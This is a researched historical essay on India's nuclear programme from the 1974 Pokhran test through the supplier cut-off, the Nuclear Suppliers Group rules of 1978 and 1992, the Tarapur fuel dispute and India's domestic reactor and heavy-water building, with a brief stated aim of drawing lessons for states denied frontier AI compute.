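# India's nuclear fuel cycle after the 1974 supplier cut-off and the 2008 exception, and what the case implies for states denied frontier compute

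## What did India's nuclear programme consist of when it tested a device in 1974?

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. It was the first state outside the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to do so openly. States that exported nuclear technology reacted by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which sets conditions for nuclear exports by consensus. For the next 34 years India could buy very little from them, and it built reactors and heavy-water, reprocessing and enrichment plants at home. In September 2008 the NSG agreed to allow nuclear trade with India again, although India had kept its weapons and still refused to join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

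How much a cut-off hurts a country depends on what it already has and what it still needs to buy. In May 1974 India had a substantial nuclear programme, much of it supplied by foreign partners. The closing sections cover what its experience implies for states denied frontier compute, meaning enough advanced chips to train and run the most capable AI models.

### The fuel cycle

The nuclear fuel cycle is the chain of steps from mining uranium through making fuel and running reactors to reprocessing or storing the used fuel. A mill turns the mined ore into a concentrate, which a conversion plant purifies and puts into the chemical form needed for the next step. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238.

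Because that share is so small, a country must either enrich its uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235 to a few per cent, or use reactors that run on natural uranium. Each atom that splits in a reactor releases neutrons that can split others, and a material called a moderator slows the neutrons down so that they do this more often. Ordinary water works as a moderator but absorbs so many neutrons that natural uranium cannot keep the reaction going, so reactors that use it need enriched fuel. Heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, absorbs far fewer neutrons, so a pressurised heavy-water reactor (PHWR) can run on natural uranium. A country that builds PHWRs therefore needs plants to make heavy water but does not need to enrich uranium.

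A fabrication plant then makes the uranium into fuel elements for the reactor. While the fuel is in use, some of its uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium and the unused uranium from the rest of the used fuel, which is waste.

Enrichment and reprocessing are the two steps that yield material for weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it much further for bombs, and plutonium separated by reprocessing can go into reactor fuel or a weapon. Operators can also get plutonium better suited to weapons by removing fuel from a reactor early. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's programme until his death in 1966, told a UN conference in 1955 that nuclear power would give many nations fissile material and that making bombs from it was "but a relatively small step" (Sarkar 2022, *Ploughshares and Swords*).

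### Natural uranium and the three-stage plan

India has little uranium and a great deal of thorium. Thorium cannot fuel a reactor by itself, but a reactor can convert it into a fissile form of uranium. In *India's Atomic Energy Programme*, Homi Sethna put the uranium reserves at 53,000 tonnes, of which 30,000 were reasonably assured, and ranked the thorium reserves among the largest in the world. Sethna chaired the Indian Atomic Energy Commission, so this is the official account, and he wrote it some years after the test.

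The three-stage plan grew out of that imbalance. In the first stage, reactors burn natural uranium and produce plutonium as a by-product. In the second, the plutonium fuels fast breeder reactors, which have no moderator and are designed to make more fissile material than they consume. In the third, reactors run on thorium. The World Nuclear Association's *India, China & NPT* dates the first outline of the plan to 1954, two decades before the test; Sarkar points to a paper that Bhabha gave at Geneva in 1958. Both dates precede the cut-off, so the plan cannot have been a response to it, though later accounts of Indian self-reliance can give that impression.

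The plan also had uses besides electricity. Sarkar argues that Bhabha promoted thorium to raise its value in bargaining with foreign suppliers, and that the planned breeders gave India an official civil reason to separate plutonium long before it had a breeder that could use it.

Natural uranium was the obvious first fuel for the plan. Gopalakrishnan (2002), in *Evolution of the Indian Nuclear Power Program*, holds that India "had to necessarily" begin with heavy-water reactors, which use this fuel, because the later stages needed their plutonium. Sethna gives a second reason, that India could run such reactors on its own resources. Canada was developing a power reactor of this type, and the two countries signed an agreement on 16 December 1963, according to a later safeguards agreement published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. The 1963 agreement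 covered a power station in Rajasthan and its Canadian counterpart at Douglas Point.

India's first power station, at Tarapur, north of Bombay, instead has two light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and enriched uranium. Sethna says India chose them to show quickly, with a proven design, that nuclear power made economic sense there. Sarkar, drawing on archives, gives more weight to money. When India asked for bids in October 1960, it preferred natural uranium, and France offered two natural-uranium reactors without safeguards. But the American bid came with a loan, finally set at $71.8 million, and Bhabha admitted to a French minister that he preferred whichever reactor he "did not have to pay for". The two explanations are compatible, but Sarkar's rests on what Bhabha said at the time.

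American officials liked the deal because India could not enrich uranium, so Tarapur would keep it dependent on American fuel. In August 1963 the United States agreed to supply that fuel for thirty years. The astrophysicist Meghnad Saha had warned Prime Minister Nehru in the mid-1950s that an American power reactor would tie India to the seller for maintenance, nuclear materials and processing, and subject the country to "the atomic imperialism of USA".

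### What India had, and who had supplied it

CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, was the most important plant for the test. Canada provided it as aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development scheme. According to the summary in the NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision and trained the staff, while India provided the site, local labour and materials. The United States sold the heavy water, and the reactor started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium and was good at producing plutonium. Indian plants produced half of its first load of fuel, and Sarkar reports that Indian fuel had completely replaced Canadian fuel by the middle of 1964.

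The Trombay plutonium plant stood next to CIRUS and separated the plutonium from its used fuel. Sarkar found that Bhabha bought the plant's designs in 1959 from Vitro International, an arm of the American company that had worked on the reprocessing plant at Hanford, where the US government made plutonium for weapons. The sale was legal and caused no controversy at the time. Sethna says that India built the plant "completely on our own and without any foreign collaboration", but Sarkar's account is more convincing because she names the seller and the year. Indian engineers did build the plant, adapting the drawings to local conditions and learning a great deal, so Sethna's claim holds for the construction but not for the design.

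It is also unclear how much of Apsara, the small research reactor India started with in 1956, was designed by Indians. Sethna says they designed everything except the fuel, which was British, but Sarkar says Britain also sent engineering drawings and technical data.

| Plant | Purpose | State of the plant | Foreign contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apsara, Trombay | Research reactor | Running since 1956 | British drawings, data and fuel |
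| CIRUS, Trombay | Research reactor, source of plutonium | Running since 1960 | Canadian reactor, US heavy water |
| Zerlina, Trombay | Research reactor | Built by 1961 | US heavy water |
| Trombay plutonium plant | Reprocessing | Running since 1964 | US designs |
| Tarapur 1 and 2 | Electricity, about 200 megawatts each | Running since 1969 | General Electric reactors, US enriched uranium and loan |
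| Rajasthan 1 and 2 | Electricity, 220 megawatts each | Unit 1 in operation from 1975, according to Sethna; unit 2 under construction | Canadian design and major equipment |

The US National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 156* (1972) lists six Indian power reactors running or under construction. Besides those at Tarapur and Rajasthan, the six must include two heavy-water units near Madras, for which Indian engineers had full responsibility. India also mined uranium, made reactor-grade uranium metal and fuel elements at Trombay, and produced some heavy water at Nangal in the north. A school at Trombay had been training nuclear scientists and engineers since 1957.

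The main capability India lacked was enrichment. Sethna says that India had not developed it because a commercial plant would not be economical for a single power station, and India had a contract for that station's lifetime supply of fuel. Even in heavy-water reactors, where India meant to be independent, imports made up 45 per cent of the first Rajasthan unit. In 1974 the programme therefore had nearly every step of the fuel cycle on a small scale, but its power stations still depended on two foreign governments.

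### Two kinds of safeguards, and the treaty India refused

Safeguards are the inspections and records that outsiders use to check that nuclear material stays in civil use. Facility-specific safeguards cover particular plants or materials, normally those a foreign supplier has provided. Full-scope safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a country, so all its nuclear facilities are open to inspection (Carnegie Endowment, 2006).

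India accepted only the first kind, and reluctantly. During the negotiation of the IAEA's founding statute, Bhabha had objected that controls would follow plutonium from an aided project into every later use, in "an infinite chain of control". He also said they would fall only on countries that needed help. He gave way on Tarapur because the Americans would not sell without safeguards, and the Rajasthan station came under safeguards too. The Trombay plutonium plant had none because India had built it.

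The CIRUS reactor predated the IAEA's inspection system, and its controls amounted to little more than a promise of peaceful use. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified American papers, calls the safeguards lax. Under the terms for the fuel that Canada supplied, set out in another document from the Archive, India would keep the records, inspect itself and audit the fuel once a year, and Canada could ask for a joint audit.

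Joining the NPT would have replaced this patchwork with inspection of India's whole nuclear programme. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states and may keep their weapons. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving up the option of building weapons and accepting full-scope safeguards.

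China had tested its first nuclear device in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and so was allowed to keep its weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had not tested by the treaty's cut-off date and could join only by renouncing nuclear weapons. It called the treaty discriminatory. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body whose account is friendly to India, adds that distrust of China and Pakistan across the Indian political spectrum ruled out signing. India was less isolated in staying out than it later became, because by May 1974 only 94 states had signed the treaty and 79 had ratified it.

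### The test

India had the means to make a bomb years before it made one. When the plutonium plant was finished in 1964, American intelligence analysts concluded, in a note that Sarkar cites, that India had already paid most of the capital cost of a small weapons programme. They also noticed that the operators of CIRUS were changing its core every six months, which was unusually often for such a reactor. This suited the production of weapon-grade plutonium, although research and training could also have explained it. By September 1972 the National Security Council study put the cost of a rudimentary weapons programme at only $10–20 million a year.

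India probably decided to test in about 1972. George Perkovich, a historian of the programme quoted by the National Security Archive, conjectures that concentrated work on the device's components began that spring and that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations in September.

The plutonium for the device came from the CIRUS reactor. India announced a yield of 12 kilotons, but outside analysts estimated 4 to 6 kilotons from seismic records. The government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, a term then used for blasts meant for mining or earth-moving, and denied any intention of building weapons. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work on the device, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb.

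### Did India break its promises?

India had made two promises relevant to the test, neither of which mentions explosions in the passages quoted here. It had promised Canada that it would use the reactor and "any products resulting from its use" only for peaceful purposes, as Abraham and Ramana quote it. In a contract of March 1960, it had also promised the United States that it would use the heavy water only for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", according to a cable from the State Department (1970).

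India's case rested on that omission. It argued that a peaceful explosion did not break its promise, and the NPT did not bind India because it had never joined. The argument was less odd than it now sounds, because the United States was itself offering to provide peaceful nuclear explosions to NPT members and could hardly deny that an explosion could be peaceful.

The United States answered that no one could tell the technology of a peaceful explosive from that of a weapon, so developing one amounted to developing the other. This is hard to dispute as a point of engineering, and Abraham and Ramana, critics of the Indian programme, say the same. It is weaker as a reading of the contract, because Washington spelled it out to India only in late 1970, ten years after the sale. The Indians replied, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, that they did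 not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. At about the same time, after Indian statistics on plutonium production had stopped appearing, Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India that Canadian plutonium must not go into a nuclear device of any kind.

By 1974, India knew how both suppliers read the promises and had openly rejected that reading. It would be hard to show from the wording alone that India broke its promises, but Canada is unlikely to have thought in 1956 that it was giving India a source of plutonium for explosives.

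Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India immediately after the test. Its foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, declared that trust between the two countries "was gone", according to The Statesman. Canadian ministers have since been careful to distinguish the CIRUS reactor from CANDU, the Canadian line of power reactors that includes those at the Rajasthan station. In a reply recorded on openparliament.ca, one minister told Parliament that India had not used CANDU technology to make the device.

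Washington's response was milder. On the day of the test, the American diplomat Schneider wrote in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974) that if the plutonium had come from CIRUS, "we have a problem" with the Indian government. He added that India did not accept the American interpretation and that he found no deception in its public statements on nuclear policy. A month later, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger conceded to Sharp that American safeguards had been "lousy" (UMD Digital Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'*, 1974). That June, the United States went ahead with a shipment of enriched uranium for Tarapur.

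## How did supplier states cut India off after the test?

The cut-off took eighteen years to complete. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once and formally ended it in 1976. In 1978 the United States passed a law barring fuel sales to countries that, like India, refused to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors. The suppliers as a group did not adopt such a rule until 1992. Before then, other suppliers could sell India a reactor or fuel if India let inspectors check how it used them, and the Soviet Union and France both did so.

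### Kissinger's suppliers' conference

American officials were already worried about nuclear exports before the test. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states that belonged to the NPT, kept a "trigger list" of goods whose export required safeguards. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), the list left out enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT, did not belong to the committee. In March 1974, two months before India's test, an American interagency committee warned that other suppliers might ignore the list if they feared that France would undercut them by selling without safeguards.

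The test made closing these gaps urgent. On 2 August 1974 Kissinger told his staff to go ahead with a conference of suppliers and to approach Moscow and Paris first. He did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" over a danger that threatened other countries first. His advisers offered him either a large public conference or a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the latter.

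*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, lists the five points in the American invitation. Suppliers would sell only for peaceful uses and only under safeguards. They would show special restraint over weapons-grade material, enrichment and reprocessing. They would also require buyers to physically protect nuclear material, and perhaps set strict conditions for regions at risk of conflict.

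By December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend a meeting of nuclear suppliers. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, including France, and American officials doubted that Japan would join without France either. This let France set terms. Its diplomats feared appearing to join a cartel of nuclear "haves" against countries outside the NPT, which France itself had not joined. Foreign Minister Jean Sauvagnargues asked that the group decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. Kissinger accepted all of this on 18 April 1975. A week later Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany met in London. The group was first known as the London Club and later as the NSG.

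Bringing in France had a serious drawback. Decisions required consensus, so any member could block one, and France blocked the decision that mattered most to India.

At the meeting of September 1975, Canada argued that suppliers should sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards. France replied that this would amount to imposing the NPT on countries that had refused it. Stewart found that British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and two more that would agree if France did. The United States had also leaned towards this condition in its invitation, but Kissinger would not risk losing France over it. That November the members agreed on guidelines that did not require full-scope safeguards. George Vest, a senior State Department official, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing nuclear capabilities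 by itself. This was a serious limitation in India's case, because India already had a reprocessing plant and a reactor to feed it.

### What the 1978 guidelines required

The group kept its guidelines secret for two years, then published them because of press leaks and talk of a secret cartel. Fifteen governments sent identical texts to the IAEA, which issued them in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254 (IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978)).

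The most important sentence for India, in paragraph 4, reads "Suppliers should transfer trigger list items only when covered by IAEA safeguards". This called for facility-specific safeguards, so a supplier did not have to ask about the buyer's other plants. The guidelines do not name India, require buyers to join the NPT, or ban sales to India.

A buyer also had to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive device, which closed the gap India had relied on in 1974. If a buyer exploded a device, the suppliers would consult one another and could agree to stop their sales. The guidelines set no penalty for the explosion India had already carried out.

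The trigger list covered almost everything a country would need to import for a heavy-water reactor programme:

- complete reactors, and major parts such as pressure tubes, control rods and fuelling machines;
- uranium, plutonium and thorium above small quantities;
- zirconium tubes, which hold the fuel, above 500 kilograms a year;
- heavy water containing more than 200 kilograms of deuterium a year, or about one tonne of heavy water;
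- plants for enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication and heavy-water production.

The conditions were harsher for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants. Suppliers were to "exercise restraint" in selling these. A country that did buy one had to accept safeguards on every plant of the same type that it started up over at least the next twenty years, because suppliers would presume that it had copied the imported technology. The guidelines allowed such purchases but made them unattractive to India, which wanted to keep its own plants closed to inspectors. If India had bought a single heavy-water plant abroad, it would have had to open later Indian plants that used the same process.

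Some members wanted to go further. Czechoslovakia and Poland declared in covering letters that they would sell only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The Soviet Union wrote only that it would keep trying to get suppliers to agree on that principle, which left it free to sell to India until the others agreed.

The Soviet Union had already used that freedom. In September 1976, India told the IAEA that the Soviet Union would supply 200 tonnes of heavy water for the second Rajasthan reactor, according to an American telegram from that year in the Ford Library. India would put the heavy water under safeguards, as the guidelines required.

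### Canada and the United States act alone

Canada's break with India was less immediate than it appeared. Sharp, the foreign minister, suspended nuclear cooperation and stopped all other aid except food, fertiliser and debt relief, but The Statesman points out that he did not terminate the cooperation. The Canadian cabinet was divided, and some ministers expected the partnership to resume. Sharp's successor, Allan MacEachen, and several of his colleagues ruled that out because they thought India had been duplicitous. Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan* gives more weight to the talks that followed the test. Canada tried to get stricter safeguards, failed, and ended the relationship in May 1976. The two accounts are compatible, since a government that felt deceived would have been unlikely to accept the old safeguards.

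The London guidelines did not require Canada to do this. Canada endorsed them in 1978 but added that it would also apply "other principles considered pertinent by it", reserving the right to be stricter than the group.

American policy changed more slowly. President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared more about proliferation than his predecessors had, and in 1978 he signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The act barred exports of nuclear fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not have IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, a condition France was still blocking in London. After a two-year grace period, the act applied to existing customers as well as new ones, which shut India out.

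The act did not bind other countries. The GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, found that the act's short-term effect had been limited, partly because other countries had not widely accepted it.

### Why the group stopped meeting

In 1977 the Carter administration also pressed the NSG to adopt full-scope safeguards. Most members were in favour, but France and West Germany refused, and the French talked of withdrawing. The group held a full meeting that September and did not hold another until March 1991.

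The National Security Archive attributes the gap in the group's meetings to disagreement over what to do next, especially about full-scope safeguards. Stewart agrees but puts more of the responsibility on the United States. Carter's main concern was reprocessing, and his officials moved that question into a separate international study of the fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had sidelined the full-scope question. France argued that the group had finished its work and that more meetings would offend developing countries. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue.

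Stewart thinks the members could have kept meeting without settling the dispute, and that stopping did real damage. His evidence is Pakistan's purchase of inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current. The trigger list did not cover these dual-use goods, which are common in factories but also used in centrifuge plants that enrich uranium. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters. With no group to turn to, British officials had to approach other governments one at a time, and controls took several years to put in place. The guidelines also left these goods uncontrolled for India.

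During the long pause, no common rule barred suppliers from selling to India under safeguards. Each supplier decided for itself, and the American act bound only the United States.

### The 1992 rule

Two events revived the group. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly with imported dual-use goods. France also changed its mind about the NPT. It told the other suppliers in March 1991 that it was ready to move on full-scope safeguards, and it joined the treaty in August 1992. Once France was committed to joining, a full-scope rule was much easier to adopt because it no longer threatened trade among the group's members.

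The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Warsaw and adopted a rule on full-scope safeguards on 3 April 1992 (IAEA, *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards Adopted by the Adherents to the Nuclear Suppliers*, 1992). Under the rule, members should not authorise exports of trigger-list goods or technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it has an agreement in force with the IAEA for safeguards on all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. India refused such safeguards, so the rule excluded it without naming it. Until then, a member could sell India a reactor under facility-specific safeguards without breaking the group's guidelines.

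The rule had two exceptions, and suppliers to India came to need both:

- A member could sell to a country without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, if the goods were essential for the safe operation of an existing plant and that plant was under safeguards.
- The rule did not apply to "existing agreements and contracts", although members stressed the importance of bringing all supplies into line with it.

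Members also agreed at Warsaw to control dual-use exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) mentions a list of about 65 items. In a written answer that July, a British minister told Parliament that 27 countries had agreed to the new controls and intended to have them working by the end of the year (Hansard (1992)). The new list made it harder for a country that had lost access to complete reactors to buy ordinary industrial equipment and build its own plants.

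The strictest part of the cut-off therefore lasted sixteen years, from 1992 to the 2008 exception, not the thirty-four years that accounts of India's isolation usually give. Even then, it depended on NSG members choosing to comply, because the group is voluntary and its guidelines are not international law.

### The fuel for Tarapur

In the dispute over Tarapur, for example, the 1978 act made it almost impossible for the United States to keep its 1963 agreement to supply fuel for thirty years.

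India's agent had applied for licences to export spare parts and two batches of fuel, each containing almost 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to about 2.7 per cent. On 16 May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses American nuclear exports, voted 4–0 that it could not approve the applications (*Memorandum and Order*, 1980).

The State Department had argued that the fuel fell within the two-year grace period because the applications dated from before 10 September 1979 and the first shipments should have left before 10 March 1980. The commissioners replied that Congress had meant the condition to take effect on a fixed date, like a "guillotine". Otherwise, they reasoned, an application could remain pending in Washington for years and still be exempt.

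The commissioners had the stronger argument. The act required safeguards on all of a country's peaceful activities "at the time of the export", which points to the date of shipment, not the date of application. A legal opinion for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also quoted Nye, who had told Congress shortly after the act passed that buyers had two years to put all their peaceful activities under safeguards.

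American law also required a buyer to promise not to use American supplies for any explosive device and not to reprocess the fuel without American consent. The commissioners' second objection was that, because of peculiarities in the US–India agreement, they could not find that India had met these conditions. Commissioner John Ahearne had voted for a shipment in March 1979, when Prime Minister Morarji Desai had turned India away from nuclear explosions. He changed his vote after Indira Gandhi returned to power, because she had not ruled out more "peaceful" explosions.

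India had considerable leverage because it was storing about 200 tons of used American fuel, which contained more than a ton of plutonium. A bomb needs only a few kilograms. According to Commissioner Victor Gilinsky's separate opinion, India had made it clear that if supplies stopped, or perhaps even lapsed, it would consider itself free to reprocess this fuel. Gilinsky thought giving way would be a mistake. He saw no emergency, since India had enough fuel to run Tarapur until early 1983, and he expected other countries to quickly ask for exemptions of their own.

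Carter overruled the commission on 19 June 1980. The act let the president authorise an export if withholding it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter 1980), he approved 39,718 kilograms of uranium and the spare parts. He argued that a refusal would let India claim the United States had broken the agreement, while continued supply would keep American controls on the fuel already in India. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier, and Carter also wanted better relations with India. He repeated the State Department's view of the grace period and said his decision set no precedent.

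Congress could block the shipment only if both chambers voted against it. The House rejected it 298 to 98, but the Senate let it through 48 to 46, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One (State Department's *Editorial Note*).

Carter and Gilinsky both had a point, since ending supply to India risked losing control of a large stock of plutonium, while continuing it weakened a law that was two years old. American officials had been looking for a way to stop supplying the fuel themselves even before the vote. A historian's conference abstract, *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, reports that by late 1979 Washington had settled on France to take over the American fuel commitment because it wanted a supplier that was neither the United States nor the Soviet Union.

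After American law stopped US fuel shipments to Tarapur, France, a US ally, supplied the station instead, with Washington's encouragement. This broke no rule France had accepted, because Tarapur was under safeguards and the NSG guidelines in the 1980s required nothing more.

The arrangement would have been hard to continue under the 1992 rule, because the original thirty-year commitment was due to run out in 1993 and a new French contract would have needed full-scope safeguards. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* lists China as the other supplier of the 1980s and 1990s, and Russia from 2001. China was not among the fifteen governments that had sent the 1978 guidelines to the IAEA.

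Russia was an NSG member, and its fuel sales were harder to justify. It had no Tarapur contract from before 1992, so only the safety exception could cover the sales. That justification was weak because a reactor that runs out of fuel can shut down. An operator might need new pumps or control equipment to keep an old reactor safe, but it needs fuel mainly to produce electricity.

Late in 2004 Russia deferred to the NSG and declined to supply more uranium for Tarapur. In March 2006, while the United States was working towards an exception for India, Russia agreed to resume supply. The NSG's rule had not changed in between, so the reason for the reversal must have been political.

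### How Kudankulam escaped the rule

Russia made its other large sale to India under the exception for existing contracts. In 1988 the Soviet Union agreed to build two light-water reactors at Kudankulam, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, and to provide the financing and enriched fuel. Each reactor would produce about 1,000 megawatts, more than four times as much as the units at Rajasthan. The plant would be under IAEA safeguards, so the agreement complied with the NSG guidelines of the time. Russia inherited the agreement, which predated the 1992 rule change.

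This case is straightforward on paper, but other suppliers were uneasy about it. British officials had left Warsaw understanding that members could honour old contracts but would bring them into line "as soon as possible". Stewart reports concern in the group by 1994 that Russia was breaking its commitments by supplying India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant.

Russia and India changed the terms in 1998, six years after the rule came in. Under the 1988 agreement, India would have sent the used fuel back to Russia, but the new supplement allowed India to keep it, reprocess it and use the plutonium in its civil programme. Construction began only in March 2002, a decade after the Warsaw meeting.

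The 1992 statement does not define "existing agreement" or limit how far the parties can amend one. Russia could therefore claim that Kudankulam was still the project agreed in 1988. But the supplement gave India more control over plutonium than before, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to move old contracts towards the new standard. The contract let India import two large reactors while the rule was strictest, although neither produced electricity until 2013.

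The table lists the main refusals up to 2006. The replacement supplier was usually a government that had not yet accepted the condition or that relied on an exception to it.

| Item denied | By whom | From when | Did another supplier step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help and equipment for the Rajasthan reactors | Canada | Suspended in 1974, ended in 1976 | The Soviet Union supplied heavy water for unit 2; India took over the remaining work |
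| Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants | NSG members, through "restraint" and strict conditions | Guidelines agreed in 1975, published in 1978 | India built its own |
| Enriched uranium for Tarapur | United States, under the 1978 act | March 1980, though Carter authorised two more batches that June | France, then China and Russia |
| New reactors and other trigger-list goods | All NSG members | April 1992 | Russia, under the 1988 Kudankulam agreement |
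| Dual-use goods for nuclear plants outside safeguards | NSG members | Agreed in April 1992, for introduction by the end of that year | Unclear |
| Enriched uranium for Tarapur | Russia | Late 2004 | Russia itself resumed supply in 2006 |

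## How did India replace the reactors, materials and fuel it could no longer buy?

India could build its own heavy-water reactors within about a decade of its 1974 nuclear test. It took longer to make enough heavy water to fill them, and Indian mines have never produced enough uranium to run them all. India still imports the fuel for Tarapur because its enrichment capacity has remained so limited.

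### Reactors

The second reactor at Rajasthan was still under construction when Canada suspended its help. Indian factories made its calandria (the tank that holds the heavy water and the fuel channels), steam generators and fuelling machines. Sethna put imports at 30 per cent of this unit, down from 45 per cent for the first. The second reactor joined the grid in November 1980.

Some of the delay was India's own choice. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, Canada wanted India to promise peaceful use of other plants as well, and in 1976 India accepted an expensive delay at Rajasthan rather than agree. The Wisconsin Project is an American group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons and severely criticises India's programme.

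India's choice of reactor made it easier to build more without foreign suppliers. A light-water reactor needs a single heavy steel pressure vessel, while a pressurised heavy-water reactor (PHWR) holds its fuel in many narrow pressure tubes. Indian industry could make the tubes but not the vessels, which the World Nuclear Association gives as one reason why India adopted the PHWR in 1964, ten years before the cut-off.

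Even so, manufacturers were hard to find. Sethna wrote that often no single company had all the machinery for a component, so the Department of Atomic Energy divided the work among several companies and assembled the parts itself. The department also made some parts of the coolant channels because no company would take the job. He put imports at 12 per cent for the Madras station and about 9 per cent for the next one, at Narora in the north. India was still building both when he wrote, so these figures were partly forecasts.

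Sethna expected the first Madras reactor to start up in 1980, but it did not join the grid until July 1983, partly for lack of heavy water. The second followed in September 1985. Each reactor's output later fell to 170 megawatts, and India restored it to the full 220 only after replacing much of their cores between 2002 and 2005.

At Narora, India settled on a standard design with earthquake-resistant buildings, two independent systems for shutting the reactor down quickly, and a double containment building. Sethna planned to repeat the design at two more sites before moving to a larger one. India built twelve reactors of this type over more than twenty years, which gave Indian companies repeat orders for the same parts. The engineering group Larsen & Toubro made heavy components for 17 PHWRs.

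| Type of PHWR | Units | Gross output of each | Joined the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian design, completed by India | Rajasthan 2 | 220 megawatts as designed | 1980 |
| First under full Indian responsibility | Madras 1 and 2 | 220 megawatts | 1983 and 1985 |
| Standard Indian design | Narora 1 and 2, Kakrapar 1 and 2, Kaiga 1 to 4, Rajasthan 3 to 6 | 220 megawatts | 1989 to 2011 |
| First larger design | Tarapur 3 and 4 | 540 megawatts | 2006 and 2005 |
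| Current design | Kakrapar 3 and 4, Rajasthan 7 | 700 megawatts | 2021 to 2025 |

The larger reactors came much later than planned. In 1979 Sethna already intended to build 500-megawatt units, which would use twice as many pumps and steam generators of the existing size so that Indian industry would not have to make bigger parts. The first large unit, Tarapur 4, joined the grid 26 years later. Construction itself went well, and the reactor started up about five years after the first concrete was poured, seven months ahead of schedule.

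The 700-megawatt reactors have been less successful. India poured the first concrete at Kakrapar in November 2010 and expected four units by 2017, but only three were on the grid by March 2025. Supplier denial cannot explain the delay, because construction began two years after the 2008 exception. The Nuclear Power Corporation of India, the state company that builds and runs the reactors, blamed late deliveries by Indian manufacturers and a dispute over who would pay for an accident. Some equipment again came from foreign partners. The French company Alstom and an Indian manufacturer jointly won the turbine contracts for the first four units.

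India also replaced CIRUS, the reactor that produced the plutonium for its 1974 test. Dhruva, a 100-megawatt research reactor that Indian engineers designed and built at Trombay, started up in 1985. It runs on natural uranium and heavy water, and no foreign supplier has any claim over its plutonium. The World Nuclear Association assumes that both reactors served mainly military purposes. India shut CIRUS down at the end of 2010.

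India has not built a large light-water reactor of its own. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, as the Trombay establishment is now called, has designed a 900-megawatt one, but the design has no site yet. The centre's experience with this type comes from much smaller reactors for submarines. India's two operating large light-water reactors, at Kudankulam, are Russian. In August 2026 a government factsheet, the Press Information Bureau's *Nuclear Energy Technology in India* (2026), counted 24 operating power reactors, of which 20 are PHWRs.

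### Heavy water

Each Madras reactor needed about 250 tonnes of heavy water to start. India had bought its first heavy-water plant, at Nangal, from Germany in 1962. The Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* counts seven more, built with help from France and Switzerland, although Sethna says the one at Kota in Rajasthan used Indian technology.

For years, fires and breakdowns kept stopping these plants, and the one at Talcher, in the east, had made only about ten tons in total by the end of 1994. According to a 1986 article in Foreign Policy, which used published production figures, the plants had a combined capacity of more than 300 tonnes a year but had never made more than 50 before the financial year 1984–85. At that rate, filling one Madras reactor would have taken the country's whole output for five years. The reactors also leaked, and the first Rajasthan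 unit lost 100 tonnes between 1977 and 1981.

India could import heavy water for the Rajasthan reactors because they were under safeguards. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament in March 1983 that imports had reached 547.6 tonnes, most of which came from the Soviet Union. But India wanted to keep inspectors out of the Madras reactors, and openly importing heavy water for them would have required inspections. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* says that India let a finished reactor at Madras stand idle for two years in the early 1980s rather than accept them.

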